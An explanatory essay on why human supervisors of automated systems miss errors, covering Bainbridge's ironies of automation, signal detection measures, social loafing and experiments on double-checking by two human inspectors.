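# Social loafing, diffusion of responsibility and the vigilance decrement in human oversight of automated systems

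## What people do when they supervise automated systems

Human oversight of automated systems means having a person monitor, check or approve a machine's work and be able to step in when it goes wrong. This person is a supervisor, whatever their job title. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have relied on human oversight for decades, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires it for high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Supervisors often miss the errors they are there to catch. Psychologists have several explanations for such failures, but they developed some of these for groups of people or for lone observers on long watches, and it is not obvious which ones apply to a person paired with a machine.

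An inspector in an electronics factory may check circuit boards that a robot arm with a camera has already examined. The robot puts a red mark on every defect it finds, such as a cracked capacitor, a scratch or a soldering fault that could cause a short circuit. The inspector has to find and mark the few defects it missed, and she can remove marks she thinks are wrong. Factories have good reason to keep the inspector, because machine vision sometimes overlooks the finest cracks or mistakes a grain of dust for one, and people can often tell the difference. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) built a laboratory version of this job in which the robot left five defects unmarked.

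### Three forms of supervision

The inspector checks finished work. Other supervisors monitor a process while it runs, or approve each of a machine's actions before it takes them. These jobs differ in what the supervisor can see and what she can still change. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate the requirements for monitoring from those for intervening. To monitor well, a supervisor must have the relevant cues available, notice them, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an action that would still help.

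Continuous monitoring gives people the most control, in principle. An operator in a chemical plant's control room watches the process as it changes and can stop it or take over manually before any damage occurs. But the operator has to know what the readings should be at that moment and act before the fault does harm. The same problem arises with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), watching an agent work can catch mistakes early, but users often can't keep up.

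A finished circuit board, by contrast, does not change while the inspector examines it, so she can return to a suspicious corner and compare it with a faultless board. But she has no record of how the robot inspected the board, so she cannot tell whether a missing mark means that the robot examined that spot properly and found it sound or that its camera never picked up the crack. She can correct or reject the board, which is all the power she needs as long as it has not left the factory. Someone who reviews an agent's work after it has sent an email can no longer correct or stop that email.

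Approving actions in advance lets a supervisor stop harm before it happens, but the supervisor sees only one proposed step and can usually only accept or reject it. Some systems offer more choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product, Bedrock Agents, that can ask for simple confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details of an action before it runs. Poor information is often a bigger problem than limited choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code inside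 the script. Even a clear prompt may not be enough, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action, such as in earlier steps.

In practice people combine these forms. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers monitor agents in real time and review their work later, but also set an agent's limits and draft a plan with it before it starts. This preparation may leave fewer errors, but someone still has to find the ones that remain. People also move between forms as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises usage data from the AI company Anthropic, in which experienced users of its coding agent more often let actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent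 more often. People who approve fewer individual actions may therefore have switched to monitoring rather than stopped supervising, though the summary doesn't show whether their interruptions catch the errors that approvals would have caught.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper mainly about process industries, explains why the job left to the operator is so hard, and later writers keep returning to its explanation. Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are of two general kinds, monitoring the automatic system and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it fails.

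Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Takeovers also happen when something has already gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

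Bainbridge thought part of the monitoring task was impossible for people. They cannot keep up visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Also, if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, an operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the company found inadequate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

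The paper supports its argument with scattered studies and examples, but does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. (At one plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.) Its account of takeover applies only loosely to the circuit-board inspector, who never has to steer a running process, although she too could lose practice if she came to rely on the marks. The "impossible task" applies even less to her, since she can see some cracks that the robot cannot, and fits better where the machine is supposed to outperform the people who check it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that situation in some areas of medical diagnosis with AI, but also cites cases in which human operators caught automated systems' errors. Much seems to depend on whether the supervisor has information or abilities that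 the machine lacks.

Later researchers grouped these difficulties under the term "out-of-the-loop". *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes how automation turned people who performed tasks into supervisors, who understand less of what the system is doing, rely on it too much and are less vigilant. The term covers several causes that may need different remedies.

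### Omission and commission errors

A supervisor can make two kinds of error. In an omission error, she fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows a wrong machine recommendation without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. An inspector makes an omission error if she passes a cracked board because the machine did not mark the crack. She makes a commission error if she accepts the machine's red mark on a speck of dust and a sound board is scrapped. With an AI agent, approving a harmful action that the agent proposed is closer to commission, while overlooking a harmful action for which it never asked permission is closer to omission.

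Skitka measured both omission and commission errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. General inattention is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would have affected both groups. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the instruments contradicted all six and the students knew that the instruments were always accurate. Commission errors can't be compared between the groups, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. Overall, students with the aid still performed better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared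 with 84 for those without it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The number of defects the inspector finds is an imperfect measure of her work because it depends both on how well she can tell a defective board from a sound one and on how readily she reports a defect. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two. It supposes that each board gives her an impression of how defective it looks. Boards with a missed defect look worse on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because a fine crack can resemble a harmless line. She reports a defect whenever the impression passes a threshold, called her criterion.

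Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Heeger, in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses a radiologist looking for tumours to explain how sensitivity differs from willingness to report a signal. Better information or training reduces both missed tumours and false alarms. A doctor who only becomes more willing to say "tumour" misses fewer tumours but sends more healthy patients for biopsies.

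Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the hit rate (the share of defective boards that she reports) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of sound boards that she reports). The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here c is the position of the criterion. She leans neither way when c is zero, and towards passing the board when it is positive.

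Suppose she receives 1,100 boards, 100 of which contain a defect the robot missed. At first she finds 84 of them and raises 23 false alarms. Later she finds only 69. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

| Outcome | At first | Lower sensitivity | Stricter criterion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hit: defect present, she reports it | 84 | 69 | 69 |
| Miss: defect present, she passes the board | 16 | 31 | 31 |
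| False alarm: no defect, she reports one | 23 | 67 | 6 |
| Correct rejection: no defect, she passes the board | 977 | 933 | 994 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Criterion, c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At first, z(H) is about 1 and z(F) about −2, so d′ is 1 − (−2) = 3 and c is −(1 − 2)/2 = 0.5. In both later cases, z(H) has dropped to 0.5. If her sensitivity has fallen, z(F) rises to −1.5, and false alarms nearly triple because she confuses the two kinds of board more often. If her criterion has become stricter, z(F) falls to −2.5, and false alarms almost vanish because she can tell the boards apart as well as before but wants more evidence before she reports a defect. Better lighting might help in the first case. In the second, it would make more sense to tell her that a missed defect is worse than a false alarm.

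Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same analysis for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. For unfairness, someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anything can count as a hit. The formulas also assume that both groups of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, which researchers cannot test with yes-or-no answers alone. A good machine also leaves few errors to count. If the machine misses five defects, an inspector's hit rate can take only six values, and a perfect score makes z infinite unless the researcher applies a correction.

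### Five reasons for a missed error

If the inspector approves a board with a cracked capacitor that the robot left unmarked, she may have put less effort into inspecting the board because the robot had already checked it. Skipping parts of the board or looking at it for less time would be signs of this, though mental effort can drop without either.

Or she may have felt less responsible for the result. People who feel less responsible often make less effort, but a conscientious person can search carefully out of habit while regarding the outcome as partly the robot's responsibility. She might notice a faint line and let it go, though she would have reported it if the decision had been hers alone.

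Her attention may also have failed. In the study by Cymek and colleagues, participants who worked after the robot searched about as long and as widely as those who worked alone, but found fewer of the five defects. Cymek and colleagues suggest that some participants looked at defects without noticing them. Attention can also fail when someone works without a partner, for example late in a long, uneventful shift.

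Misplaced trust is a mistaken belief about the machine. After hundreds of boards on which every mark the robot made was right, the inspector concludes that a board without marks is sound. Some trust is reasonable, since a robot that finds 95% of defects needs less checking than one that finds half. Her trust is misplaced when she relies on the robot more than its record justifies. Trust can reduce effort, which makes it hard to separate from social loafing, but she could also know the robot was poor and still make less effort because the job was shared.

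Signal detection measures can help narrow down why a supervisor misses a problem, but they can't establish the cause. Low effort and failing attention would both tend to reduce sensitivity. Trust in the system and a weak sense of responsibility could make the supervisor's criterion for reporting a problem stricter, and could also reduce sensitivity if they led the supervisor to search less.

Finally, she may have been unable to judge the work, perhaps because the crack was too fine for her to see, just as a user cannot assess a script if the approval prompt does not show its code. To find out, one could give her the same board without the robot's marks, when she is rested and knows that nobody else will check it. If she searches carefully and still misses the crack, urging her to be more diligent will not help, and she needs a magnifier, better training or a different test.

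## Social loafing: what it is and what causes it

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. An inspector who tries less hard because a robot has already checked her board may be doing this. The idea comes from experiments in which people pulled ropes, clapped and shouted. At first it was not obvious that effort had much to do with the results.

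### Groups that existed only in the participant's mind

In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how much force men exerted when they pushed or pulled a load in different ways. Psychologists long knew his work only from a short German summary published in 1927. In that summary, one man pulled 63 kg on average, three men together pulled 160 kg, and eight pulled 248 kg, less than half of what eight men would pull separately. According to *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986), comparing groups with individuals was only a secondary interest for Ringelmann, and he attributed the groups' poor performance to bad coordination, though he knew that motivation could play a part.

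Poor coordination fits these figures closely. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) describes a calculation by the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who counted the links between people who have to coordinate. Two people have one link, three have three, and eight have 28. If every link wastes about a seventh of one man's pull, groups of two, three and eight should work at 93%, 86% and 50% of their capacity. The figures in the summary were 93%, 85% and 49%, so there was little reason to suspect that anyone was trying less hard.

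In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) removed coordination from the task. They first repeated the rope pull with 17 groups of six male students, and found that pairs pulled at 91% of their capacity, threes at 82% and sixes at 78%. Then they tested 36 men one at a time, each with five confederates who posed as fellow participants. Each man stood blindfolded at the front of the rope, supposedly because the researchers were studying visual feedback. When he thought the others were pulling with him, he was pulling alone. The confederate behind him swayed the rope an inch or two, too little to affect the gauge, and the man heard occasional sounds of exertion. During rests he could take off the blindfold and watch the confederates pull as hard as they could. None of the men became suspicious.

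Men who believed they had one partner pulled about 90% as hard as they did alone, and men who believed they had two or more pulled about 85% as hard. Only one person was pulling, so poor coordination cannot explain the drop. Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort also accounted for virtually all of the loss in real groups. That seems right for pairs, but real groups of six lost 22% and imaginary ones only 14%, so reduced effort leaves about a third of the loss in groups of six unexplained. Ingham and colleagues also warned against comparing their two studies too strictly.

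Another problem was that anyone who was not pulling stood and watched, so a man pulling alone had five spectators and a man in a "group" of six had none. Perhaps the solo pullers tried harder because they were being watched, and being in a group did not make anyone slacken.

In Latane and colleagues' first experiment, groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could, alone or together, always with the same eight people in the room. Sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in groups of four and 40% in groups of six. Some of that loss was unrelated to effort, because sound waves can cancel each other out and people may face different directions or be loudest at different moments.

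In the second experiment, the students wore blindfolds and headphones. The headphones played a recording of six people shouting, so nobody could hear himself or the others, and a voice announced who should shout next. On some trials the researchers switched one man's headset to a different track, on which he heard that one or all five of the others would shout with him, while the others heard that he would shout alone. With this method the researchers did not need confederates, and the size of the audience stayed constant.

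The men shouted 82% as intensely with one imagined companion as they did alone, and 74% as intensely with five. Real pairs reached only 66%, and real groups of six 36%. Reduced effort therefore accounts for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six, and poor coordination accounts for the rest. Latane and colleagues described the split as roughly half and half, and named the loss of effort "social loafing".

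In both experiments with imaginary groups, most of the drop in effort came with the first companion. This matters for double checks, where each checker usually has only one companion.

### Why people slacken

Latane and colleagues offered three explanations. One is that people may believe the others are shirking and cut back to keep things fair. Someone clapping in a group might get this impression because he is closest to his own hands and so hears himself as louder than the rest. The headphones removed this illusion, but the students might have already believed before the experiment that people make less effort in groups.

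Alternatively, the students may have tried to make only enough noise, rather than as much as possible, which would take less effort from each of them in a group. Latané and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the experimenters kept asking for maximum noise and had each group chant the instruction back. Everyone therefore knew what the task was, although some students may still not have followed the instruction.

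The third explanation is that nobody can tell who contributed what. If six people share the credit for their total noise equally, each gets only a sixth of the credit his extra effort earns. Latane and colleagues reasoned that the incentive to work should therefore shrink in proportion to group size. But effort fell far less. Men with a sixth of the incentive still made about three-quarters as much noise as they did alone. They must have had other reasons to shout, perhaps pride, or simply because they had been asked to.

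In Latané's more general theory, which covers all three, an outside demand puts less pressure on each person when it falls on several people, much as witnesses to an emergency seem to divide the responsibility for helping. But the explanation based on credit gives the clearest prediction, that people should stop loafing once others can see what each of them has done.

### What the meta-analyses found

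A 1993 meta-analysis by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies. People tried less hard in groups than alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a normal curve, the average group member tried less hard than about two-thirds of the people who worked alone. The effect was smaller among women, whom the classic experiments did not test.

People also loafed more when nobody could identify and evaluate their individual contributions, when they saw little value in the task, when they expected their co-workers to do well, and when their contribution duplicated someone else's. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, adds that loafing is more likely on simple tasks than on difficult ones, where people feel that their contribution is needed.

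Several of these causes apply to a second checker. Her work duplicates the first checker's by design. If the factory has chosen a reliable first checker, the second has good reason to expect few errors. And unless someone plants known defects or inspects the boards again, nobody can evaluate her work, because she would approve a sound board whether or not she searched it carefully.

A later meta-analysis by Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, covered 622 effect sizes and found no overall difference in effort between teamwork and individual work. This does not seem to refute social loafing, because the meta-analysis deliberately combined research on effort losses with research on effort gains. The average therefore depends heavily on which situations researchers chose to study, and large effects in opposite directions can average to zero, as seems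 to have happened here. People tried harder or less hard than they did alone depending on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with teammates.

Both meta-analyses found that people try less hard when their contribution is redundant or when nobody can evaluate it. But according to TU Dortmund's (2021) statement on its researchers' findings, making evaluation possible is not enough to make people work harder than they would alone, though an indispensable contribution can have that effect. The meta-analyses disagree about the value of the task, which made no reliable difference to the effect of teamwork in the 2021 analysis. I would therefore expect giving a second checker something that only she can find to help more than telling her how much her work matters.

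TU Dortmund also reports that effort losses seem to be larger in laboratories than in the field, so the classic percentages may overstate the losses at work. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues (2017) reanalysed field data from 302,576 swims in individual and relay races. They found effort losses in the first relay swimmers but gains in the later ones. One plausible reason is that later swimmers have fewer teammates left to make up for a slow leg. Going last doesn't guarantee extra effort in other settings, such as inspection, where the last inspector, unlike the last swimmer, affects the result only if the first one has made a mistake.

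### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams explained their findings with the Collective Effort Model. It starts from the assumption that people work hard to the extent that they expect their effort to bring about something they value. On a shared task, this takes three steps:

1. Trying harder has to improve the person's own performance.
2. That performance has to affect the group's result.
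3. The result has to matter to the person, either for its own sake or because it brings praise, money or something else she wants.

A simple version multiplies the steps:

motivation = E × I × V

E is how much an inspector's performance improves with extra effort, I is how much her performance changes the group's result, and V is how much she values that change. Because the three terms are multiplied, she has no motivation if any of them is zero. She won't search for cracks she cannot see however hard she looks (E = 0), or for cracks that someone else is certain to catch (I = 0). When she works alone, her performance is the result, so I is 1.

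As an invented example, suppose a batch of boards contains 100 defects. The second checker has a 30% chance of spotting each remaining defect if she looks quickly and an 80% chance if she searches carefully, so E is 0.5. A poor first checker misses 40% of the defects and an excellent one misses 2%, so I is 0.4 or 0.02. To the second checker, stopping a defect from leaving the factory is worth 10 points, and the extra effort of searching the whole batch carefully takes away 100 points.

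| | She works alone | After a poor first checker | After an excellent first checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defects left to find | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| Found with a quick look | 30 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Found with a careful search | 80 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Extra defects found by searching carefully | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Value of the extra defects to her, in points | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Cost of searching carefully, in points | 100 | 100 | 100 |

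She should search carefully when she works alone or after the poor checker, and take a quick look after the excellent one. The quick look is loafing, but it does little damage, because only 1.4 defects escape on average, compared with 8 when she searches carefully after the poor checker.

Her effort depends on how good she thinks the first checker is. If she mistakes a poor checker for an excellent one, she will give the boards a quick look and 28 defects will escape instead of 8. She could easily make this mistake, because she is unlikely to find what the first checker missed if she rarely searches carefully.

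Cymek describes a laboratory study of document checking that fits this pattern. The second person to check a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. The study supports the direction of the prediction but not any particular numbers, because there is no scale for measuring V and the model doesn't specify how much effort a given amount of motivation should produce.

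### Free riding, social compensation and social facilitation

"Free riding", a term from economics, is narrower than "social loafing", though writers sometimes use the two interchangeably. Free riders take a share of a common benefit but leave others to produce it, because they will get their share anyway. This is one possible motive for loafing. People can also loaf because they are discouraged or think their work is pointless, or they can ease off without noticing. Loafers may still make most of their usual effort, like the men who shouted at 74% of their solo level.

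In social compensation, the reverse of loafing, a person works harder than she would alone to make up for a weak partner. The worked example doesn't produce it. Even after a poor first checker, the second checker's motivation is lower than when she works alone (200 points against 500), because her colleague has caught some of the defects. It would exceed the solo level only if she valued each defect at more than 25 points when working in the team. She might do so if the boards were going into pacemakers, or if she wanted to protect her colleague from blame. Compensation therefore requires both a weak partner and a person who cares about the joint result.

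Social facilitation is an increase in effort, often with better performance, on simple and well-practised tasks when other people are present. The first evidence for it was supposedly Norman Triplett's 1898 report that children turned a fishing reel faster in competition than alone, but Strube re-examined the original data in *What did Triplett really find?* and found very little support for this. Hundreds of later studies have investigated facilitation, so the idea doesn't depend on Triplett's result.

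The usual explanation for why other people make a person work harder in social facilitation but less hard in social loafing is that the others play different roles. In facilitation experiments, they typically watch or do the same task separately, so each person's work can still be identified as her own. In loafing experiments, they contribute to a joint result, which hides individual contributions or makes them less necessary. Two inspectors at neighbouring benches might spur each other on if they checked separate batches but loaf if they shared one.

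### Whether people know that they are loafing

Ingham and colleagues left open whether their participants eased off intentionally. Some of the men may have realised that nobody could measure their individual pull in a group, and convincingly pretended to strain. Latane and colleagues similarly suggested that students saved their strength for the solo trials, when the experimenters could see how well each of them did. If so, alternating solo and group trials may have exaggerated the loafing. That reason for easing off would not apply to an inspector who always works with a partner.

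Asking people has not settled whether loafers know they are loafing. In an experiment that Latane and colleagues cite, people who evaluated poems and editorials in an anonymous group reported less mental effort than people who had sole responsibility, so at least some loafers know it and will admit it. But that is not the general pattern. Torka and colleagues found that people whose effort had measurably risen in a team reported the rise, while those whose effort had fallen did not report the fall. They may not have noticed it, or may have preferred not to tell a researcher.

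Cymek considers it unresolved whether people know they are loafing, and thinks the remedy depends on the answer. If they don't know, making them aware of it might help. If they do it on purpose, one has to find out why and perhaps change how the work is shared. I'm inclined to change the work in both cases, because effort varies with how dispensable and how visible a contribution is, whether or not people are aware of it. Either way, a supervisor's assurance that she checks everything thoroughly is weak evidence that she does.

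### When an observation counts as social loafing

The definition sets three conditions, and everyday examples often fail to meet at least one. First, people must share a task. Cymek and colleagues point out that loafing can't occur when a person and a robot merely work in the same place at the same time, without a common aim. Similarly, an inspector who daydreams over her own batch while a colleague checks another may be bored or tired, but she isn't leaving any of her work to him.

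Second, identifying social loafing requires a comparison with the same task done alone. Latane and colleagues mention Soviet collective farms, where families' private plots made up less than 1% of the farmland but produced 21% of the total value of farm output. This example falls short of that comparison because the families could keep what they grew on their plots, may have grown different things there, and were themselves groups. In a double check, a second checker who can see the first checker's marks may finish sooner because the marks save her work, and a researcher has to separate this from a less careful search of the unmarked areas.

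Third, researchers have to measure a fall in effort, such as less time spent, a smaller area searched or fewer readings checked. A fall in performance is not enough, because people also miss things for other reasons. In two aviation studies that Cymek describes, two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did, but the researchers could only speculate that the team members had checked less. Cymek and colleagues also had to infer a drop in mental effort from the missed defects in the circuit-board experiment with the robot.

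## Why a second human checker adds less than expected

A factory can have a second inspector recheck every board for missed defects. Hospitals do the same with drug doses and mammograms, and two people on an aircraft or a large ship may watch the same autopilot. Psychologists call this human redundancy. It is parallel when people check at the same time and sequential when they check one after the other. The idea comes from engineering, where a duplicate part makes a machine far more reliable if the two parts fail independently. Two people who know about each other may not fail independently.

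### The arithmetic of a second check

If two inspectors each catch 70% of defects, independently of each other, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of defects, so the pair will catch 91%. Cymek gives this example and adds a third inspector, who would raise the figure to 97.3%.

Now suppose that each inspector makes only a fraction e of the effort she would make alone, and that she catches proportionally fewer defects. Two inspectors then catch

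1 − (1 − 0.7e)²

of the defects. This falls back to 70% when e is about 0.65, at which point the factory is paying two people for the results of one.

| Effort, compared with working alone | One inspector catches | Two catch | Three catch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 90% | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 56% | 81% | 91% |
| 65% | 46% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 35% | 58% | 73% |

The men who thought they were shouting with one other person made 82% of the effort they made alone. Two inspectors who loafed that much would together catch about 82% of the defects. One working alone catches 70%, so the second would add 12 percentage points instead of 21. Loafing of this size would remove much of the second inspector's benefit, but the factory would still catch more defects than with one inspector.

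How much loafing a pair can afford depends on how good each person is alone. If one inspector catches a share p of the defects, two are no better than one when

e = [1 − √(1 − p)] / p

If two checkers each put in less effort because the other is there, together they may catch no more defects than one person working at full effort. Assuming they miss defects independently and their catch rates fall in proportion to effort, this happens when each drops to 56% of full effort on a task where one careful person catches 40% of defects, but at 82% where one catches 95%. Loafing is therefore more likely to cancel the benefit of a second check on an easy task. This calculation may be too pessimistic, though, because an inspector who hurries probably still sees the obvious defects.

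### Two people watching the same automation

People loaf when they monitor something together, just as they do when they pull a rope or shout together. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Skitka then tested pairs on the simulated flight tasks described earlier, with the same imperfect aid. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

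The experiment shows that a second person can fail to help, but not that anyone loafed. Skitka did not measure how often people looked at the instruments. The co-pilots also had to work on 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilots could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to get the pilot to act on it. Distraction or poor communication could have cancelled the benefit of a second person even if both people tried hard.

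Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), measured checking directly. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed a series of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, a participant had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. If the participant did nothing for five seconds, the next chamber replaced the current one. Some participants worked alone. Others were told that the person at the next workstation was supervising the same diagnoses, that neither would learn what the other found, and that only their joint performance would count.

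Participants who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. Those with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners covered 125. If they had checked independently and as often as the solo participants, they would have covered about 137, so loafing removed roughly half of the expected gain. Cymek and colleagues stress that the remaining gain, from 112 to 125, was not statistically significant and conclude that two checkers do not necessarily do better than one. But with 36 participants, a real gain of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

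The difference between the groups grew during the 48 minutes. Participants working alone checked slightly more as time went on, perhaps because they had settled into a routine, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs clearly did better than individuals in the first two four-minute blocks, but in only one of the next ten. Tiredness alone would not explain this, because it should have affected people working alone too. Yet participants with a partner did not report feeling significantly less motivated or less responsible for the task.

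The automation in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people missed one. An earlier, similar experiment with 46 participants did include surprise failures (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*). People with a partner checked less than people who worked alone, and they were also more likely to miss the failures.

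### Individual feedback as a remedy

Manzey and colleagues also had a third group, whose members had a partner but knew that the researchers would track each person's monitoring and report the results back. This group loafed less. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), also by Cymek, describes two experiments that compared the same three conditions. People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people who worked alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who had a partner and expected feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people who worked alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals.

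The participants were to receive their feedback only after the experiment, so they checked better because they expected it, not because they had learned from it. This agrees with the older finding that people loaf less when somebody can evaluate their individual contributions. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, similarly found that accountability can make people who check for errors more accurate and willing to spend longer. They also found that a person's position in a chain of checks can strengthen or obscure accountability.

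Feedback would be harder for an employer to arrange than for a researcher. In the simulated plant, the software recorded every reading that a participant opened, and the researchers knew which diagnoses were wrong. An employer does not know which defects both inspectors missed. The employer could count how many areas or readings each person examined, but people can open a reading without taking it in. A better measure would be the share of planted defects that each inspector catches. Airports could already measure this, because they insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. None of these experiments tested whether the effect of feedback lasts through months of ordinary work.

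### Checks made one after the other

When a second inspector starts after her colleague has finished, the main difference between a blinded and a nonblinded check is whether she can see his results.

Cymek reviews several experiments on sequential checks, with mixed results on loafing. In one, participants looked for flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper component. Those who knew somebody would check after them found as many flaws as those who worked alone. In a related experiment, the researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced. This should have encouraged loafing, but these inspectors did no worse than others. They could probably see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

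In 2022 Cymek and Manzey had participants check the quality of chemicals while they worked on two other tasks. Participants did not loaf when the check was blinded. In a nonblinded version, second checkers saw the verdicts of a very reliable partner, and they verified far fewer chemicals and missed more defects than people who worked alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the parallel task that only they were responsible for. First checkers did not reduce their effort. In both versions, pairs still found more defects than individuals.

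Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, which resembled mammograms, for the letter E, with the letter F as a lookalike. They had to move a small window across each image to sharpen it, which let the software record how much they examined and for how long. One image in ten contained an E. A coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long, but they could carry on.

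In the blinded experiment, which had 60 participants, neither member of a pair loafed, although Cymek had predicted that both would. Paired participants examined as much of each image as solo participants did, and for as long, even though they knew that only the pair's joint performance would count. Solo participants found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%, slightly more than the 63.7% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for one person.

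In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. A script had placed these marks, correctly marking every target in the first three-quarters of the images. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for solo participants and 8.9 for first inspectors. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. This experiment also found no clear evidence of loafing, because second inspectors did not clearly do less than solo participants.

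The script placed no marks on the last quarter of the images, as a good colleague might when tired or distracted. The second inspectors had nine targets left to find and found 3.1 on average, almost as many as the 3.2 that solo participants found. A pair's combined total was 6.1.

That total is weaker evidence of a team advantage than the result of the blinded experiment. Cymek calculated it by adding the second inspectors' finds to those of people who had really searched first, but the second inspectors had never seen those people's marks. In a genuine pair, they would have seen marks on about four of the nine targets and might have searched the rest of the images less carefully. The blinded pairs avoid this problem because their members would not have seen each other's marks anyway.

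### Why the second checker should not see the first result

An inspector who can see her colleague's marks learns how good he is. If she finds nothing to add on one board after another, she may reasonably decide that her search makes no difference, and the Collective Effort Model predicts that she will then try less hard. She would not have this evidence if his marks were hidden.

She may also be tempted to confirm each mark at a glance and skim the rest of the board, which is easier than checking all of it. Cymek found a larger loafing effect in the chemical plant than in the image search, but had expected the opposite because an alert in the plant did not show which reading was wrong, so second checkers had to go through all of them to verify it. Participants in the plant had other work to do, which may have made them readier to rely on a partner.

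In hospitals, people may also defer to a colleague. In interviews cited by Cymek about double-checking medicines, staff described a tendency to defer to authority, reduced effort, and checks neglected for lack of time. A nurse who calculates a dose before seeing the doctor's figure at least has her own answer to compare with it.

The first inspector, by contrast, may work harder when her colleague will see her results, because he can notice what she missed. First inspectors in the nonblinded image search spent more time than people who worked alone, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

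Nonblinded checks also have advantages, because a second inspector can remove a colleague's mistaken marks and may become more careful about adding her own. Second inspectors in the image search raised 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 1.6 for solo participants and 3.8 for first inspectors. Cymek suggests that they had adopted a stricter criterion. Similarly, in a Dutch study of breast cancer screening, blinded double reading detected marginally more cancers than nonblinded reading but also produced slightly more false alarms.

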